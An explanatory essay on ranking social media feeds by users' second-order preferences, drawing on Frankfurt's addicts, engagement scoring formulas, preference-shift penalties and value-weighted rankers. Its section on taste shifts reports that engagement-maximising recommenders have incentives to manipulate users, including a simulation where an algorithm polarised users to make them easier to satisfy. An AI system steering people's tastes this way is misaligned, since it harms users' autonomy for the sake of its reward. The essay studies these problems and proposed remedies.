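# Ranking content by what people want to want: second-order preferences as a target for recommender systems

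## What is a preference about one's own preferences?

A recommender system is a program that chooses which items from a large stock a person sees, and in what order. Such systems fill the feeds of Facebook, X, Instagram and TikTok, the home page of YouTube and the rows of films on Netflix. Most of them rank items mainly by how likely the user is to click, watch, like, comment on or share them. Some philosophers and AI researchers think this standard leaves out something important. People also have preferences about their own preferences, as when someone enjoys a thing and wishes she did not. These are called second-order preferences, or wishes for short, and the proposal is that recommenders should serve them alongside, or even ahead of, the tastes they are about.

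### How a feed gets its order

The platforms keep their algorithms secret, but company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents have revealed a good deal about them. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) uses these sources to reconstruct a common design with four stages.

During moderation, the first stage, automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them to be ranked lower later. Candidate selection then cuts possibly millions of items down to about 500 that might interest the user. On a feed built around the accounts a person follows, the candidates are mostly new posts from those accounts; elsewhere, a small version of the main ranking model that needs less computation picks them. The full model then scores each candidate, and the system sorts them from highest to lowest. Re-ranking adjusts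 the list as a whole so that, for example, five posts about the same quarrel do not fill the top. Instagram's Explore page penalises successive posts from the same author.

Scoring is the stage that matters most here. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on recommenders and authenticity, quotes a simplified scoring formula from Thorburn and colleagues:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

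Pr(like) is the probability that this user will like this post if she sees it, as estimated by a model trained on past behaviour. Dwell time is how long she will look at the post. The weights reflect how much the platform values each kind of response. Engineers can set them by hand, vary them by user, or let an algorithm choose the weights that best serve one overriding measure, such as retention (whether people keep coming back). The last three terms concern the quality of the item and do not depend on the user's response, which is why Thorburn and colleagues insist that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. Still, the predicted responses form the core of the score, and "engagement ranking" is the usual name for ordering content by them.

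This method is still in use. X released the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). According to X's description of the code, a transformer (the type of neural network behind today's chatbots) predicts engagement probabilities for each post, and a weighted combination of these gives the final score.

Suppose a user called Marta spends most evenings watching outrage clips, short videos of strangers behaving badly under furious captions. She enjoys them but wishes she did not. The model gives the next clip a 10% chance of a like from her, an 8% chance of a comment, a 3% chance of a share, half a minute of viewing and a 5% chance of being clickbait. With dwell time in minutes, the clip scores 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.30 + 2.00 − 0.50 = 2.14. A long report on her city's water supply has a 12% chance of a like, 1% of a comment, 2% of a share and 0.4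 minutes of viewing, with no penalties, and scores 0.12 + 0.03 + 0.20 + 1.60 = 1.95. The clip ranks above the report, even though she is slightly more likely to press "like" on the report. These figures are invented, but the structure of the formula is real, and it has no term for Marta's wish, so every score would stay the same if she lost the wish but behaved as before.

Economists would say that the formula uses revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person does. Stated preferences are those a person reports when asked. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes known faults in both kinds of evidence. People can only choose among the options in front of them, so their choices reveal little about options they never had. When asked, they may misreport what they want, and the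 wording of the question can affect the answer. Platforms have mostly relied on behaviour. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), systems that used people's ratings of content fell out of favour because they were worse at predicting what users would do.

Behaviour alone reveals little about what a person wants. Brown gives the example of a man who scrolls past one video and stops on another for twelve seconds. He may like such videos and want more. He may have stopped because the video caught his eye, even though he thinks the whole genre is a waste of time. He may have hated it and watched anyway, or his wife may have started talking to him. A system that records only the twelve seconds will treat all these cases alike.

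### Frankfurt's addicts

The standard account of people's desires about their own desires comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have or not have some first-order desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans seem to form second-order ones.

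His best-known illustration is a pair of drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to it. One hates his addiction and fights it every way he can, without success. This unwilling addict has conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain, and he also wants the desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict but does not care which desire wins. Counting doses would not distinguish the two men, just as counting clips watched would not distinguish Marta from a user who watches as many without reflecting on it.

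Frankfurt also distinguishes wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to govern what one does. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and might sensibly make sure that he cannot. Frankfurt reserves the term "second-order volition" for wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves one to act.

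Marta's wish is ambiguous. She may want to stop feeling drawn to outrage, or she may be content to keep feeling drawn to it as long as the pull no longer determines how she spends her evenings. People who say "I wish I didn't like this stuff" rarely specify which they mean. To fulfil the first wish, a feed would have to help change what she is drawn to, while the second would require it to help her not act on the pull she already feels.

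Later writers use "second-order" more loosely than Frankfurt does, so the term needs a strict definition. Brown describes second-order desires as the ones we reflectively endorse, and gives the example of a lawyer who took up the law to please her parents and really wants to paint. On Frankfurt's definition, her desire to paint is first-order. Her second-order desire is that the desire to paint, and not the desire to please, should determine how she lives. Similarly, "I want to see more science" is a first-order preference about a feed, however sincere and well considered, while "I wish I were the sort of person who enjoyed science" is second-order.

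The definition doesn't make a second-order desire wiser than the first-order desire it concerns. Frankfurt says in a footnote that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, and that they need not rest on moral grounds. A recommender therefore needs a separate argument for deferring to them, and another for where to stop, since people can also have desires about their second-order desires.

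### Liking a thing, and liking that one likes it

Frankfurt wrote about desires, while recommender researchers mostly write about preferences, meaning likings for one thing over another. The distinction carries over without much trouble. Ashton and Franklin, who call a second-order preference a "meta-preference", lay out the possibilities in a two-by-two table, where one axis is whether a person likes or dislikes a thing and the other is whether she likes or dislikes that fact about herself. The table below uses their labels, with examples from Marta's feed.

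| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes that she does | Righteous pleasure: she enjoys long reports on her city and is glad of it | Righteous hatred: she cannot stand videos that mock the homeless, and would not want to be able to |
| Dislikes that she does | Guilty pleasure: she enjoys outrage clips and wishes she did not | Guilty hatred: foreign news bores her, and she thinks less of herself for it |

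Ashton and Franklin's examples are a film that somebody enjoys while wishing they didn't, and a dislike of exercise in somebody who dislikes that about himself. Engagement ranking can estimate, more or less well, whether a person wants a post, but not whether they want to want it. If someone wants both outrage clips and city reports but wishes they didn't want the clips, the ranker will treat both as the same kind of success.

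The table leaves out two things. The first is people who have no view about a given taste, and who are like Frankfurt's wanton on that point. There may be many of them, and the same person may have a view about outrage clips but none about cooking videos. The second is how strong each preference is. Marta may love the clips and mildly regret it, or enjoy them only a little and be ashamed for hours. Franklin and colleagues say in a footnote that a weak second-order preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. That seems right, so knowing which cell a person is in isn't enough to decide what to do.

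### Tastes one has and tastes one wants to have

Ashton and Franklin point out that a guilty pleasure is not necessarily one a person wants to be rid of, though many people would take the phrase to mean that. Disliking one of your tastes is a judgement about what you are like now, and it leaves open what you want to be like next year. A man may be embarrassed by how much he loves reality television and still be dismayed at the thought of finding it dull, because he would lose a pleasure and perhaps the weekly hour with the sister who watches it with him.

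They use the term "conative preference" for a preference about one's own future tastes. (In psychology, "conative" applies to any state of mind that aims at bringing something about, such as wanting or intending, so their use is narrower.) For example, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, and feels no shame about this, only a sense of missing a whole branch of cooking. They also mention the psychologist Brian Little, who described an introverted professor who acts like an extravert to teach well. The professor need not think badly of his introversion. So a person can regret a taste or want to change it without necessarily doing both.

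The difference matters considerably for a recommender, though Ashton and Franklin concede that it seems slight. Suppose a system detects that someone feels guilty about watching reality television and starts weaning him off it. If he had no wish to change, the system has overridden him in the name of his own values. Ashton and Franklin name two ways of going wrong: changing a person's tastes against her conative preferences, and keeping her from acquiring the tastes she wants, so that she stays trapped in ones she does not want. The second may happen without anyone intending it, as when a feed keeps offering Marta outrage clips because she keeps watching them.

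Marta enjoys the clips and dislikes that she enjoys them. She would also like to enjoy them less a year from now, and only this last attitude specifies how she wants her preferences to change.

### By what route

Marta may also care how the change comes about. Franklin and colleagues call this a preference-change preference, a preference about the process by which one's preferences form or alter. They count learning and deliberately shaping one's own character as acceptable processes, and manipulation and induced addiction as unacceptable. One reason they give comes from the philosopher Ben Colburn. Someone who acquires a taste through subliminal or unconscious influence cannot correctly understand why she has it, because she was unaware of the process, and this interferes with her autonomy.

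Marta might lose her appetite for outrage clips in two ways. She might read about how producers cut the clips to remove the context, and then enjoy them less. Or the platform might infer that she wants this change and, without telling her, place each clip right after something tedious until she tires of them. Either way she ends up with the same tastes, the ones she wanted, but if she objects to hidden steering, only the first way served her.

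The case is harder if Marta does not object. Some people would gladly agree to be influenced without their knowledge because they expect it to work better. Whether that is still manipulation depends on the definition. Some accounts make concealment essential, but Ashton and Franklin think a person can be manipulated even when she knows exactly how something is influencing her. In their view, manipulation differs from self-development in that the target has not given permission. On that account, Marta's blanket permission would seem to make the platform's influence non-manipulative, at least until it did something she had not foreseen when she gave it. Franklin and colleagues conclude that people have strong reason to prefer routes that are not manipulative and that serve their own goals. This is a claim about what people ought to want. Finding out what they do want takes surveys and experiments,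 and the answers may differ a good deal from person to person.

Which tastes a person wants to have is a separate question from how she is willing to acquire them, and the answers vary independently. For example, a friend could openly argue Marta into a political fury that she had hoped to avoid. She would seriously object to being furious, but not to how her friend persuaded her.

### Three things that are not second-order preferences

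People's preferences about their own preferences are hard to infer from behaviour, so learning them usually requires asking. But much of what people report about their feeds is not about these preferences.

Platforms can ask users whether a post was worth their time. The answer is often better evidence than a click, but it is still a stated first-order preference, because it is about the post. Marta may honestly say that a clip was worth thirty seconds because it made her laugh, and still wish she did not laugh at such things. Another user may call the same clip worthless and have no opinion about his habit of watching clips like it. Brown suggests that platforms use surveys to serve second-order desires, but one of his sample questions, "Would you like to see more diverse content?", is about content. A person could answer yes because she already enjoys variety or because she would like to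 become someone who does, and the survey would record the same answer.

Long-run satisfaction is also different from a second-order preference, which is about the tastes a person wants to have and which she can hold even while she feels content. Some platforms already look beyond the next click to whether people return, and Thorburn and colleagues list retention among the measures that can determine the weights. Retention is a poor guide to what people want to want, because the unwilling addict comes back every day. Asking him directly about his satisfaction would work better, since he would presumably say that he is miserable. But people can also become satisfied because their standards have changed. If Marta stops minding her taste for outrage, she will probably become more satisfied with the feed, even though her earlier wish was never met.

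A second-order preference is most likely to be confused with wanting to spend less time on an app, which is well documented and clearly resembles addiction. Brown relies on an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set screen-time limits on their phones that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. Brown compares the participants to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, and for some of them the comparison may be exact, because they did not want to be moved by their urge to scroll. That is a second-order volition. But setting a limit doesn't prove that someone has one. A student who loves her feed and is happy to love it will also set a limit if she has an exam on Friday. Marta,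 by contrast, might be quite willing to spend the full hour on the app every evening if she enjoyed different things there.

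## Why rank a feed by what people want to want?

The argument for serving Marta's wish has three steps. First, her behaviour on the app does not show what she wishes. Second, her tastes will change as she uses the app, whatever the platform intends, so someone has to decide which changes are welcome. Third, Marta should decide, through her preferences about her own tastes. The first two steps are fairly secure, though narrower than they sound, and most of the problems are with the third.

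### What twelve seconds can show

Brown lists six possible explanations for the twelve-second view described earlier. In three of them, the video merely caught the man's eye, and they differ only in what he would rather have seen. He may have no preference between that video and the one he skipped, he may prefer videos like the one he skipped, or he may want something else entirely. In the last case, we can't tell from the twelve seconds what he wants.

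Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in papers from 1973 and 1977 that a person's choices are not enough to show what she prefers. In Brown's example, someone who watches a man light a cigarette cannot tell whether he is enjoying a reward he feels he has earned or is ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen thought we need other evidence to find out, "including introspection and discussion".

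Under the strict definition of a second-order preference, nearly all of Brown's readings concern first-order preferences, because they are about which videos the man would like to see. If twelve seconds of viewing doesn't show which videos he would like to see, it doesn't show what he would like to like either. But a platform could accept all of Brown's readings and respond by asking users whether each video was worth their time, without asking what they want to want.

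A case from the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar (2024), which Brown quotes, does raise it. You might click on headlines about how some 1990s star looks today, they write, and still wish that such headlines didn't tempt you, because you value getting things done, knowing what is true and important, and spending less time on screens. The scoring formula in the previous section subtracts ten times the probability that an item is clickbait, whoever the reader is. This helps a reader who wishes she didn't click, but takes something away from a reader who likes these stories and sees no harm in them. Since both click equally often, no weight on predicted clicks could serve both.

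Brown uses "volitional alignment" to mean acting on desires that one reflectively endorses. He treats it as one dimension of authenticity (self-understanding is another) and holds that a person's second-order desires make up who she really is, even when she fails to act on them. He concludes that recommenders foster misalignment "by design", because the signals they use can't reveal such desires.

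A system that ignores a wish does not necessarily work against it. If someone enjoys long reports and is glad that they do, ranking by engagement serves both the taste and the wish. The harm falls on people whose habits and wishes conflict. Clicks and viewing time do not show second-order preferences, but some other behaviour gives evidence of them, such as muting an account one always watches, or deleting an app at midnight and reinstalling it at noon. A model might learn to predict wishes from such behaviour, but to train it, the platform would first need to know some users' wishes, which it could only learn by asking them.

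### Tastes shift anyway

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that whoever chooses a recommender also chooses, knowingly or not, some of the ways its users will change. This is most worrying for systems that learn to maximise engagement over a long period. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system that moves users towards such tastes will get more engagement, even if nobody at the platform wants this. In a simulation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes, an algorithm learned by trial and error to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, so that it could then succeed more consistently by catering to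 their polarised views.

Short-sighted systems, which aim only at the next click, can shift tastes too. According to Carroll and colleagues, nobody had yet measured in 2022 how much unwelcome influence real feeds have. The argument needs only the claim that months of using a feed change what a person likes to some degree. If the change turned out to be small, the claim would still be true, but it would matter much less.

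A platform might try to prevent such shifts, or at least remove its system's incentive to cause them, so that it doesn't have to ask users anything. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

### Fixes that avoid asking

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) models a recommender system as a diagram of causes and effects. Posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together affect clicks, which are the system's reward. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if its reward depends on how its decision influences that variable. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. The path from posts through opinions to clicks meets this condition. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may gain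 by choosing posts that stir up strong emotions. One idea to remove this incentive is to reward the system for pleasing a user whose opinions it has not influenced.

To break the path, Everitt and colleagues would reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Changing Marta's opinions would then bring the system no reward, but it would still be rewarded for showing her things she would have clicked on when she joined.

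Such a model is difficult to get. Everitt and colleagues say it must predict what the original user would click, excluding the effect of posts she has seen since, and suggest training it on how many clicks each post would receive if offered on its own. Platforms commonly train click predictors on records of past behaviour, which already contain that effect. *Discovering Agents* (2022) argues that under one plausible interpretation a system with such a predictor is still influencing the user in a goal-directed way, because its behaviour would adapt if users began to react differently to its recommendations. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), an earlier paper on the same remedy, acknowledges that proxies are also a problem. If some other variable rises and falls with the user's opinions, an incentive to control that variable may produce the same posts.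 Even a perfect version removes only the incentive. The definition ignores side effects, so a system could change Marta's opinions drastically without any incentive to do so.

Carroll and colleagues penalise preference shifts that depart from a baseline. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how tastes would develop under a new recommender. They compare the result with the user's initial tastes and with what they call "natural" preference shifts. Ideally, these would be the changes in a person who could see all the content there is and had full control over how their tastes developed. Since no such person exists, Carroll and colleagues substitute a user who gets random selections. During training, the system's reward is the sum of three measures of how engaging its chosen items are, based on the tastes the feed has produced, the user's original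 tastes, and the tastes that random selections would have produced.

They tested this on simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle, with two regions where users choose more predictably and so are easier to engage. The table gives average totals per user for three of the recommenders. (The sums are theirs and differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.)

| Engagement measured by | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Long-run, with penalty |
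|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes the feed produced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Tastes users started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes random selections would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by driving users to one region of the circle, where they enjoyed things they would have found worthless at the start. The penalty stopped most of this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, which is fair compared with the short-sighted system (about 8%) but less so compared with the unpenalised long-run one (about 30%). The penalised system unsurprisingly has the highest sum, since it was trained to maximise it. The simulation was also set up so that manipulation would increase engagement, as they acknowledge, and real users surely change in more complicated ways.

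The choice of baseline is more troubling. In the simulation, users shown random selections also drifted, towards the opposite region from the one where the engagement systems sent them. Random selections influence people's tastes too, in a way that depends on what happens to be uploaded, and calling the result "natural" doesn't mean anyone would have chosen it. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising and the execution lacking for roughly this reason.

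Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a further fix in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). Their system is still trained to get clicks, but it gets no credit for clicks gained by changing the user's tastes. It scores each recommendation by the tastes the user would have had under a baseline, which in their simulation is again a random choice of topics. Tastes still drifted, though more slowly. The simulated users' tastes changed faster the more often they saw the same topic, and a recommender that predicts well will often show people their favourite topic. Accurate recommendations were therefore enough to change tastes, and the paper concludes that removing the incentive to change them does not ensure safety.

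### Welcome shifts and unwelcome ones

Ashton and Franklin argue that solving all these technical problems would not be enough, because some people like the way content changes them. Causal analysis alone can't distinguish these shifts from unwelcome or manipulative ones, they argue, since the recommender causes both, so a system also has to learn about the user's second-order preferences.

Carroll and colleagues score an item by adding three numbers: how much the user likes it under the feed, how much she liked it when she joined, and how much she would like it now if she had been shown random selections. Suppose Marta's liking for outrage clips was 0.8 when she joined and would now be 0.7 with random selections, while her liking for city reports was 0.2 and would now be 0.3. (These figures are invented.) One possible feed has kept her on clips, and her liking for them has reached 0.9. Another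 has gradually interested her in the city, and her liking for reports has reached 0.9. Each feed now shows her what she likes best. The clip scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 and the report scores 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.4, so training would favour the feed that kept her on clips, although the other one gave her the tastes she wanted. The sum leaves out which tastes she wanted, so it would be the same if she had dreaded becoming a person who follows water-board meetings.

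The other fixes have the same gap. Under Everitt and colleagues' proposal, the system would keep serving the preferences Marta had when she joined, however much she had since come to enjoy reports. With path-specific objectives, the system would have no incentive to steer her towards a change she hopes for, and accurate recommendations would still change her in whatever ways they happened to.

Ashton and Franklin's point is convincing, but it shows only that a platform needs some standard for judging shifts. That standard could be the user's second-order preferences, an editor's view of what is good for people, or an ordinary first-order request. Marta could ask for more city reports, and perhaps in time she would come to like them without anyone asking about her tastes. For many purposes that would be enough. But someone who asks for more political news may want to be informed without becoming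 an angry person, and only a question about the tastes she wants to have would reveal that.

### Why the user's wish should count

By the 1970s, decision theorists and economists had worked out how to write such preferences down. In the 1977 paper, Sen proposed that people can rank not only things but also whole orders of preference. If Marta's feed offered only outrage clips, city reports and cooking videos, there would be six possible orders in which she might like them. Her actual order puts clips first. She can also rank the six orders by which she would most like to have, and put one that begins with reports at the top. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey took a similar view in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974), where people have preferences between propositions. "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is itself a proposition, so a smoker can prefer smoking and also prefer that he preferred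 not to smoke, without contradicting himself.

Sen and Jeffrey show that the wish makes sense. Whether anyone should act on it came up in media policy and economics before anyone asked it about feeds. Cass Sunstein, in "Preferences and Politics" (1991), observed that citizens may support serious public broadcasting while watching situation comedies themselves, and thought a democracy could properly act on such considered judgements. The economist David George argued in *Preference Pollution* (2001) that markets are good at giving people what they want but bad at giving them the wants they would like to have, much as they are bad at keeping rivers clean. George's description fits feeds well, though users give attention instead of money.

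Brown defers to second-order desires on the ground that they are more truly ours. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, gives a related reason that does not depend on finding a true self. He argues that a person is autonomous only if she can respond to good reasons and if the reasons she acts on cohere with her commitments and plans. In his example, a user called Alice sees her friends' party photos and starts to feel that her own life is dull. An advertisement then appears for a concert by a band she only vaguely enjoys, and she buys tickets. The algorithm had learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements after such photos. Graff does not call this manipulation, because the standard accounts require an intention and it is unclear who had one. He objects that the platform predictably puts her autonomy at risk and could refrain. This would explain why Marta's wish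 deserves a hearing if it expresses what she cares about elsewhere in her life, and why a passing whim about her tastes deserves much less.

Another argument, probably the strongest, is comparative. If the feed is going to affect Marta's tastes anyway, some standard will determine how. That standard is now mostly predicted engagement. Marta's own view of which tastes to have may be confused or badly informed, but she has a better claim to decide than the platform does, and her view is certainly a better guide than a random selection of videos.

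### How much it should count

On the strongest view, a second-order preference overrides the first-order preference it is about. The philosopher Alfred Mele has at least entertained a decision theory that works this way. It gives bad results when the second-order preference is weak. A careful saver might half wish he enjoyed spending, but that doesn't mean he ought to empty his account.

A milder view is that a wish to have a desire gives that desire extra weight. Some philosophers reject this too and treat the wish as one more preference to weigh against the rest. Because it is a preference about tastes, it matters to an action only to the extent that the action changes or preserves those tastes. On their view, whether Marta should watch a clip tonight depends on how much she would enjoy it and whether watching it would make her like clips more.

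This view suits recommenders rather well, because changing and preserving tastes is part of what they do. Suppose an evening of clips is worth 6 to Marta and an evening of reports is worth 3, but reports would be worth 10 if she came to enjoy them, as she wishes to. Thirty evenings of reports she doesn't yet enjoy leave her 90 worse off than clips would. If her tastes then change, she gains 4 an evening and makes up the loss in 23 evenings. If there is only a one in five chance that her tastes will change, the expected gain is 0.8 an evening and making up the loss takes 113 evenings. If her wish is weak, so that enjoying reports would be worth only 6.5, it takes 180 evenings even when the change is certain. Under this calculation a weak wish does not override a strong liking, as Franklin and colleagues wanted, and the feed needs no special rule.

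The numbers are invented, and a platform would struggle to find the real ones. But the example shows that a wish should mostly affect what a feed contains over months, and should seldom decide whether a particular clip appears tonight. The example fits less well if Marta doesn't mind still being drawn to clips and only wants them not to take over her evenings. She then prefers an evening of reports even while clips tempt her, so her preference applies directly to tonight's feed, whether or not her tastes change.

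### Wishes that come from shame

The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel described a man who desires things like Porsches, wishes he didn't, and decides to get rid of the wish instead because it is spoiling his fun. He may well be right. People also pick up wishes about their tastes from parents, churches and classmates, and some of those wishes are worse than the tastes themselves. For example, a man from a family that despises homosexuality might enjoy videos made by gay couples and wish he did not. A feed that served his wish would gradually remove those videos and add to his shame.

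Two of Brown's cases add to the difficulty. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. If the services had first asked her what she wanted to like, she would probably never have seen these recommendations. Brown also invents Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a lot of content aimed at conservative women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and tries harder to distance herself from her family. But perhaps she sees such content only because she lives in a neighbourhood with many Muslims. Brown remarks that there is no point in trying to overcome a trait you don't have.

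To remedy Farah's mistake, he proposes a recommender that explains its choices. For House's case, he proposes a system that tells users what patterns it has found and asks whether they would like more. Both would help with wishes that rest on error or ignorance, but they would do little for the ashamed man, who may understand his tastes perfectly and still want to be rid of them.

Counting only wishes that fit a person's commitments, as Graff's account might suggest, does not help either, because the man's shame may fit a devout life well. Brown mentions the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that authenticity is a moral ideal only if a person's second-order desires relate to publicly shared values. That could make matters worse, since stigma is a shared value in many places. A platform can at least avoid mistaking shame for a request. Ashton and Franklin's distinction between a guilty pleasure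 and a wish to change implies that it should not start removing the videos because it has detected guilt. It should also let the man drop his request as easily as he made it. But if he sincerely and repeatedly asks for the videos to be removed, a defender of second-order preferences must either grant the request or accept some standard by which certain wishes do not count, and the claim that the wish is more truly his own does not provide that standard.

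### Overruling present choice

Another complaint is that ranking a feed this way is paternalistic. Marta is an adult who opens the app and watches the clips, and it is not obvious that the platform has any right to withhold them. Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want* argues that regret does not prove compulsion. It cites a survey of more than 3,000 students in which 74% had tried to cut down on their phone use. But most people also say they want to sleep more or drink less, and nobody treats every gap between what people intend and what they do as an addiction. Regret may only mean that people with limited attention are choosing between competing goods. Most can regain control by deleting an app or changing a setting, and doing so may even strengthen their self-control.

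The same essay concedes that not everyone has the energy to resist dozens of times a day, and that self-control has always depended on arranging one's surroundings so that good choices are easier. Marta can delete the app or set a limit, which is enough if her problem is time. But only the platform can reorder the posts so that the feed stops appealing to the taste she regrets.

Paternalism ordinarily means replacing a person's judgement with someone else's. If Marta has told the platform which tastes she wants, and can change her mind, the judgement is still hers. Ashton and Franklin would go further and have the system ask before showing her something likely to change her tastes, if it could predict this. They compare this to film ratings, which warn people what a film contains and leave them free to watch it.

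The complaint has more force when the platform infers a wish that the user never expressed. Schuster and Lazar's reader has a higher-order preference against clickbait only if she cares about productivity and accurate information. Many well-meaning designers might assume she does, and their system would then impose their values on her as if they were her own. An expressed wish can also become a burden. If Marta asked in January for fewer clips and wants to laugh at one in June, both preferences are her own, and the platform needs a reason to favor the earlier one. The weighing described above provides a reason when the clip would noticeably strengthen a taste she still wants to lose. Otherwise, the platform should show her the clip.

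### Whether satisfying preferences justifies a feed at all

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, question the assumption, common in this discussion, that recommenders estimate people's preferences and use them to find items that are good for them. They read this as a welfare justification, which measures how well off people are by how far their preferences are satisfied, and call it "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that researchers in the field have no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and rely on old economic theories that decades of work in psychology and philosophy have contradicted. They also doubt that recommender systems use information about the preferences that matter for welfare at all.

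This supports the first step of the argument, since it is another reason not to infer preferences from clicks, but it also casts doubt on the third. If satisfying people's preferences does not reliably make them better off, satisfying their preferences about preferences may not either. The philosopher Peter Railton has proposed that a person's good consists in what he would want himself to want if he were in an idealised state, but Farah and the ashamed man are not in that state. Marta's actual wishes are at best evidence of what she would want in such a state, and some wishes would be better evidence than others.

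A defender can give up the claim about welfare and argue from autonomy, as Brown and Graff do. A feed should then respect Marta's wish because it is hers, even if she would have been just as happy with the clips. This avoids Khosrowi and Beck's criticism, but it weakens the case for anyone who hoped that such a feed would make people better off, and it depends heavily on whether the wish really is her own. If users of a feed built on their second-order preferences turned out to be no more satisfied than before, that would seriously weaken the welfare argument but leave the autonomy argument almost unaffected.

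## How could a ranker turn such a wish into an order of posts?

A ranker sorts posts by numerical scores, and a platform could use Marta's wish to enjoy outrage clips less to order her posts in four ways. It could raise or lower the scores of posts according to the wish, choose posts for their expected effect on her tastes, rule out feeds that would push her tastes the wrong way, or ask her before her tastes change. The formulas below are illustrations, and the numbers for Marta's feed are invented to show how each design behaves.

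### Changing the weights

The simplest design adds a term to the score that platforms already compute:

Score = predicted engagement + L × the sum, over all attributes, of (wish × how much the post has the attribute)

An attribute is a feature of the post, such as outrage or length, scored from 0 to 1. A wish runs from −1 (Marta wants to like this less) to +1 (she wants to like it more). L sets how much weight all her wishes together get relative to engagement. Suppose her wish is −1 for outrage and +0.5 for long-form reporting, and the ranker has three posts to order.

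| | Engagement | Outrage | Long-form | Score at L = 0.2 | Score at L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage clip | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Friend's photo | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Long report | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

At L = 0.2 the clip loses 0.18 and still comes first. At L = 0.5 the order is reversed. The reversal happens between L = 0.375, where the photo overtakes the clip, and L = 0.4, where the report overtakes the photo. Below that range Marta's wish has no effect on the order, and above it the clip, which she enjoys most, comes last. A real feed has hundreds of posts, so the change would be more gradual, but somebody would still have to pick L, because her wish doesn't determine its value.

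*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a working ranker of this kind for X. A large language model reads each post and scores from 0 to 6 how strongly it expresses each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, taken from Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the program multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. A score of 6 for caring adds 6 points to a post if the user's weight for caring is 1, and subtracts 6 if it is −1. The formula has no engagement term because the program only reorders posts that X's algorithm has already picked for the user.

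*BONSAI*, a system for the social network Bluesky by El Malki, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), takes written instructions instead of slider settings. A language model scores each post from 0 to 10 by how well it fits what the user wrote, and the system drops posts that score 0. It then ranks the remaining posts separately by fit, recency and popularity, and combines the three rankings using weights the user chose.

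Written instructions can express exceptions that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose Marta doesn't mind anger in a serious investigation, and her feed includes one with engagement 0.5, outrage 0.6 and long-form 1.0. At L = 0.5 it scores 0.45, the same as the clip. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights miss preferences that depend on combinations of values. In *BONSAI*, Marta could write the exception down.

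Mistakes in this design come mainly from the attribute scores. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared their model with human ratings of 4,562 posts, it was off by an average of 0.95 points on the six-point scale, slightly less than a single human rater (1.07). On Marta's scale that is about 0.16. If the model understated the clip's outrage by that much, the clip's score at L = 0.5 would rise from 0.45 to 0.53, just below the photo. Many errors will be larger than the average. El Malki and colleagues had seven people check posts from 14 of their feeds against the instructions. They rated 70% of the posts relevant or better, but thought that 7% should have been excluded. That 7% matters most to someone who has asked not to see a kind of post, though she can at least see the mistake and complain about it the same evening.

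A more basic problem is that both systems start from what people want to see. If Marta sets the weight on outrage to −1, the program ranks posts the same way whether she wants fewer clips or wants to like them less, so it treats her second-order preference as an ordinary request. This may be fine. If she doesn't mind being drawn to the clips as long as they don't take over her evenings, a feed that ranks them last gives her what she wants.

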